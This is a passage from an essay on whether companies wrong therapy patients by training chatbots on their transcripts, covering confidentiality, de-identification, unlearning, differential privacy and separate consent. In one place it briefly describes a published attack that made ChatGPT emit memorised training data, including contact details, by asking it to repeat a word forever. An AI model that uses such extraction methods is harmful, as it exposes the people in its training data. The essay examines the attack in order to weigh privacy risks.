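A patient could instead complain that the company betrayed a confidence. Confidentiality limits how a listener may use information, as well as whom they may tell. Suppose a farmer tells his solicitor in confidence that a railway company wants to buy his land, and the solicitor quietly buys the field next door. The farmer could feel betrayed even if the solicitor told nobody and the farmer got the price he wanted. English law has long treated unauthorised use of confidential information as a possible breach of confidence, even without disclosure.

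This explains the complaint about the 2019 message without requiring a general right to control information. The woman confided in her therapist to get help, and the company used what she said for its own purposes. One objection is that the solicitor used a fact about the farmer, whereas the company used a de-identified message to find patterns in how people talk. The Court of Appeal accepted a similar argument when it allowed pharmacists to sell anonymous prescription data. The objection is weaker for therapy because transcripts are so hard to anonymise. If a patient talks about leaving the priesthood after his twin brother's funeral, software can remove his name, but people from his parish would still recognise him.

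Some companies have also made specific promises. In 2022, Talkspace's chief legal officer told three US senators that "all data related to their treatment is strictly used for therapeutic purposes". A patient who relied on that statement could feel misled by the chatbot, though the officer was answering questions about sharing data with technology companies, and Talkspace might say that a therapy chatbot is therapeutic. Spring Health, another platform, promises more clearly in *How Your Session Recording Is (and Isn't) Used* that it will never use a patient's data "for purposes unrelated to your treatment". Training a general chatbot on transcripts would be hard to reconcile with that promise. Larrauri and his co-authors say it is unclear where Spring Health and similar companies get their training data, so there is no evidence that Spring Health has broken its promise.

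### A complaint about something else

Perhaps the company has not infringed anyone's privacy, and patients object for other reasons. Larrauri and his co-authors compare the transcripts to the cells of Henrietta Lacks, which researchers took in 1951 without her consent and grew indefinitely. Most people who are troubled by her story are troubled mainly that others used a part of her without asking, and that medicine gained a great deal from it, rather than by what anyone learned about her. A Talkspace patient might object that her account of the worst year of her life is now part of a product, or that the product may one day replace therapists like the one who helped her.

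This explains part of the complaint well, and it still applies when nobody could ever identify the patient. But it does not explain why the content matters so much. Suppose Talkspace trained a program on patients' login times to predict when its servers would be busy. That would be just as commercial, and the company would not have asked anyone, but hardly anyone would mind. Patients object to training on transcripts partly because they are intimate. Confidentiality fits both parts of the complaint best, since patients confide intimate things and do so for a purpose.

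### When only a machine reads the transcript

If no employee reads the messages and only the training program processes them, it is not obvious that anyone has learned anything. Posner argued in 2005 that intelligence agencies do not invade privacy by having computers sift through data, because a computer is not a sentient being. If the access account requires *someone* to come to know the information, it also implies that processing by a computer alone does not invade privacy.

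Many people seem to share this view. Lyra's chief clinical officer said at the launch that shame can stop people from taking the first step towards care, and that AI opens another path. If someone is ashamed to tell a therapist about her drinking but not to tell a chatbot, she evidently does not see the chatbot as a person finding out.

Software can now do much of what once required a human reader. If an insurer's program scanned a transcript and raised the patient's premium, she would take little comfort in knowing that no human had seen it. Calo made the same point about software that keeps a passenger off a flight. Anyone who says that only human readers matter has to explain why a company should be free to use a computer for something it could not have a clerk do.

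Training falls somewhere between these cases. When the program processes the woman's message about her baby, its parameters change slightly, making it a little better at predicting what frightened new mothers say. This is more like a therapist's general experience than knowledge of a particular patient. But if the finished chatbot could complete her message word for word, it would be natural to say that it contained information about her. On the access account, she would lose privacy only when a user got the chatbot to reproduce the message and realised whom it was about. Under Lundgren's right against risk, she would have a complaint before then, provided the risk was substantial.

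People usually read the transcripts too. Lyra says it may use recorded sessions for purposes including quality assurance and training, and some of that work probably involves people reading transcripts.

### What models can repeat

The best-documented exposure of Talkspace messages happened in a lawsuit. A nurse practitioner used Talkspace after losing her job, and later sued her former employer for pregnancy discrimination. The employer's lawyers got a court order for her records, including her messages to her therapist. Keeping transcripts is therefore dangerous even when no AI model is involved. But companies that want to train chatbots have a reason to keep them, and Lyra Health's *Consent for Coaching and Other Participation Terms* allows the company to keep de-identified session content indefinitely.

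Models can also expose training data directly. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while, it sometimes produced passages from its training data instead. For about $200, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, some containing people's contact details.

In 2025, Salman Ul Hassan Dar and colleagues trained image generators on medical scans. Such generators are meant to produce realistic scans of patients who do not exist, so that hospitals can share those instead of real ones. The team used a separate program to look for generated scans that were copies of real ones. It classed about 37% of the patient data as memorised and about 69% of the generated scans as copies. Larger training sets reduced memorisation, and training for too long increased it. A chatbot trained on millions of conversations may memorise much less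 than these image generators did.

Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues, also in 2025, tested a public model trained on de-identified hospital records, much like a small version of Foresight. They gave it increasing amounts of a patient's history and checked whether it could fill in the rest. It is hard to tell memorisation from good prediction. A model that predicts insulin for a patient with diabetes has learned some medicine, but one that predicts a shark bite in 2017 from an ordinary list of check-ups has probably memorised that patient's record.

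They found that the model was more likely to reveal information about a patient when the attacker already knew more about them. This is fairly reassuring, because someone who already knows the dates and results of a dozen of your blood tests has little need to attack a model. They also thought that some patients, such as those with unusual conditions, may need more protection, and that it matters what the model reveals, since a person's age is much less sensitive than an alcohol problem.

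Therapy transcripts differ from such records in ways that probably increase the risk. An attacker might need only a sentence that the patient often opens with, and her former husband would know one. Patients also return to the same stories. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, language models generated it about a thousand times as often as a passage that appeared once. Patients rarely repeat themselves word for word, so the effect would be smaller for them. But developers can easily remove exact duplicates, while the same story told in different words is harder to find. I know of no published test on a chatbot trained on real therapy sessions, so it is hard to say how large the risk is.

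### Taking a transcript back

If a patient lets a company train a chatbot on her transcript and later changes her mind, the company can delete the transcript but, as with hospital records, not its effect on a model it has already trained. Upheal, which makes note-taking software for therapists, tells clients that withdrawing consent "does not work retroactively" (Glassman, in *Opting out of de-identified data use for AI improvements*). Larrauri and his co-authors say the GDPR's right to erasure likewise loses much of its force once a company has built personal data into a complex system.

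De-identification makes it even harder for patients to withdraw their transcripts. If the company has destroyed every link between a patient's name and her transcript, it can no longer find the transcript to delete it. If it keeps a code linking them so that it can delete the transcript on request, someone could use the code to identify her. A company therefore cannot easily offer patients both complete anonymity and a right to withdraw.

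Retraining the model for each such request would be far too expensive, so researchers have tried adjusting the finished model to behave as if it had never seen certain data, which is known as machine unlearning. These methods can fail badly. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several that were designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten. When the researchers stored the same models in compressed form, as companies often do to save memory, the figure rose to 83%.

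Regulators can do more than an individual patient. In 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission made the company behind a weight-loss app for children destroy any models it had built with unlawfully collected data. Destroying a whole model removes the need to find each child's contribution. This is a strong remedy for unlawful collection, but it doesn't help a patient who consented and then changed her mind.

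### Differential privacy

Developers can instead limit in advance how much any one record affects the model. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee of this kind. Suppose D is a set of transcripts that includes a certain patient's, and D′ is the same set without it. A training method M is differentially private if, for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

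and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, including her transcript can multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the stronger the protection.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that her employer will use the chatbot to work out that she has bipolar disorder if her transcript is not in the training data. With an ε of 1 and a δ of 0, including the transcript can raise the chance to at most 1% × 2.718, or about 2.7%. With an ε of 0.1, the limit is about 1.1%.

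Developers usually achieve this by changing the training process. At each step, they calculate how each example would adjust the model's parameters, cap the size of that adjustment, and add random noise to the total. The noise hides the effect of any one example, but it also makes the model less accurate. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained this way from the start, with an ε of 2. Google found no sign in its tests that the model had memorised training passages, but it performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

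The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Google's applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, but a therapy session might run to 6,000 words. For one sequence, an ε of 2 allows a 1% risk to rise to about 7.4%. For two, ε is effectively 4 and the limit is about 55%. For three, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. The actual risk may still be tiny, but the guarantee no longer ensures that. A therapy company would need to treat all of a patient's sessions as one record, and would then need more noise or many more patients.

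Suppose a company trains with differential privacy, using a small ε, on the transcript of a woman who has said no. If only harm matters, she has almost nothing to complain about, because the chance of anything bad happening to her is nearly the same as if the company had left her out. The right against risk gives her little either, since the added risk is so small. But on a control account that covers use, she has the same complaint however small ε is, because the company used her transcript after she refused, and differential privacy gives her no say over that.

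The guarantee even weakens the company's excuse for ignoring her, because it means the chatbot would have been almost the same without her transcript. The company therefore can't say it needed hers in particular. It could truthfully say that it needs many patients' transcripts and can't let everyone refuse, but that is a reason to persuade enough people to agree.

The guarantee also does not protect people from what a model learns about people in general. If the chatbot's developers discovered that patients who describe their sleep in a certain way often become too ill to work, an employer could apply this finding to a woman whose transcript was never in the data. Larrauri and his co-authors worry that such profiles can lead to discrimination even when nobody can identify the people in the data. A patient cannot prevent this by refusing to take part.

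### Asking separately

Larrauri and his co-authors propose that regulators, insurers and health systems require companies to ask patients for permission to train AI on their data, separately from their consent to treatment. Patients would have to opt in, and the company would have to tell them in plain language what data it would use, what it would infer from that data, what it wanted to build, and what commercial arrangements were involved. For Lyra, this would mean letting patients have the automatic note without contributing to AI development.

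This is practical, because Upheal already does something close to it. It uses a session to improve its AI only if both the therapist and the client are opted in. Therapists are opted in by default, but Upheal treats clients who never see the request as having refused. California lawmakers have considered a narrower rule in a bill whose April 2026 version prohibited anyone from recording or transcribing therapy without specific consent (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). But a rule about recording may do little for patients who type their messages.

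Larrauri and his co-authors concede that separate consent may create barriers for some users. People often sign up for therapy when they are in distress, and another form gives them one more reason to give up. A company could lower this barrier by waiting a few weeks before asking. It should probably also have someone other than the therapist ask, so that patients can refuse without feeling that they are letting her down.

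Companies would also have less data, though that is a smaller problem for chatbots than it was for Foresight, whose developers wanted to predict illness across a whole population. If only a tenth of Talkspace's users agreed, and they wrote as much as the average user, the company would still have 14 million messages.

The more serious problem is that the patients whose transcripts are most needed might refuse to share them. Talkspace's chief executive told investors that a safe chatbot must be able to recognise delusions. Patients who believe that someone is spying on them are perhaps the least likely to let a company study their messages, so the training data might underrepresent the people the chatbot could hurt most. Price and Cohen point out more generally that data that leave out some groups can produce biased predictions about them. A duty to share data, like the one Porsdam Mann and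 his colleagues defended, is most plausible here, because these patients' transcripts might prevent deaths.

But companies could get such data in other ways, such as by recruiting people who have recovered from psychosis, explaining the project and paying them. Some patients do sell their sessions. A website once offered $50 for 45 minutes of clear audio, according to WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated*. A psychologist who investigated suspected that the buyer was training a chatbot, but nobody could identify the buyer. She did not object to the idea in principle, because human therapists have long learned from recorded sessions. A company that identified itself and explained its project could presumably recruit patients more respectably.

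Even with a good form, few patients could say whether an ε of 1 is good enough, or check whether a company has tested its chatbot for memorisation. Larrauri and his co-authors therefore also want patients and their organisations to help govern these systems, for example by sitting on boards that review how companies use data. They admit this might slow innovation. A board could judge technical safeguards much better than a patient filling in a form, but its approval should not replace her answer, because it may approve a project she would refuse.

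Separate consent also leaves out the other people discussed in the transcript. A patient in therapy talks about her husband's temper, her sister's abortion and her son's arrest. If she opts in, the company can train on all of it without asking her husband, sister or son. De-identification and differential privacy may protect them from being recognised, but on the control account they should have a say too. Asking them would be absurd, since she would have to tell her husband what she had said about him.
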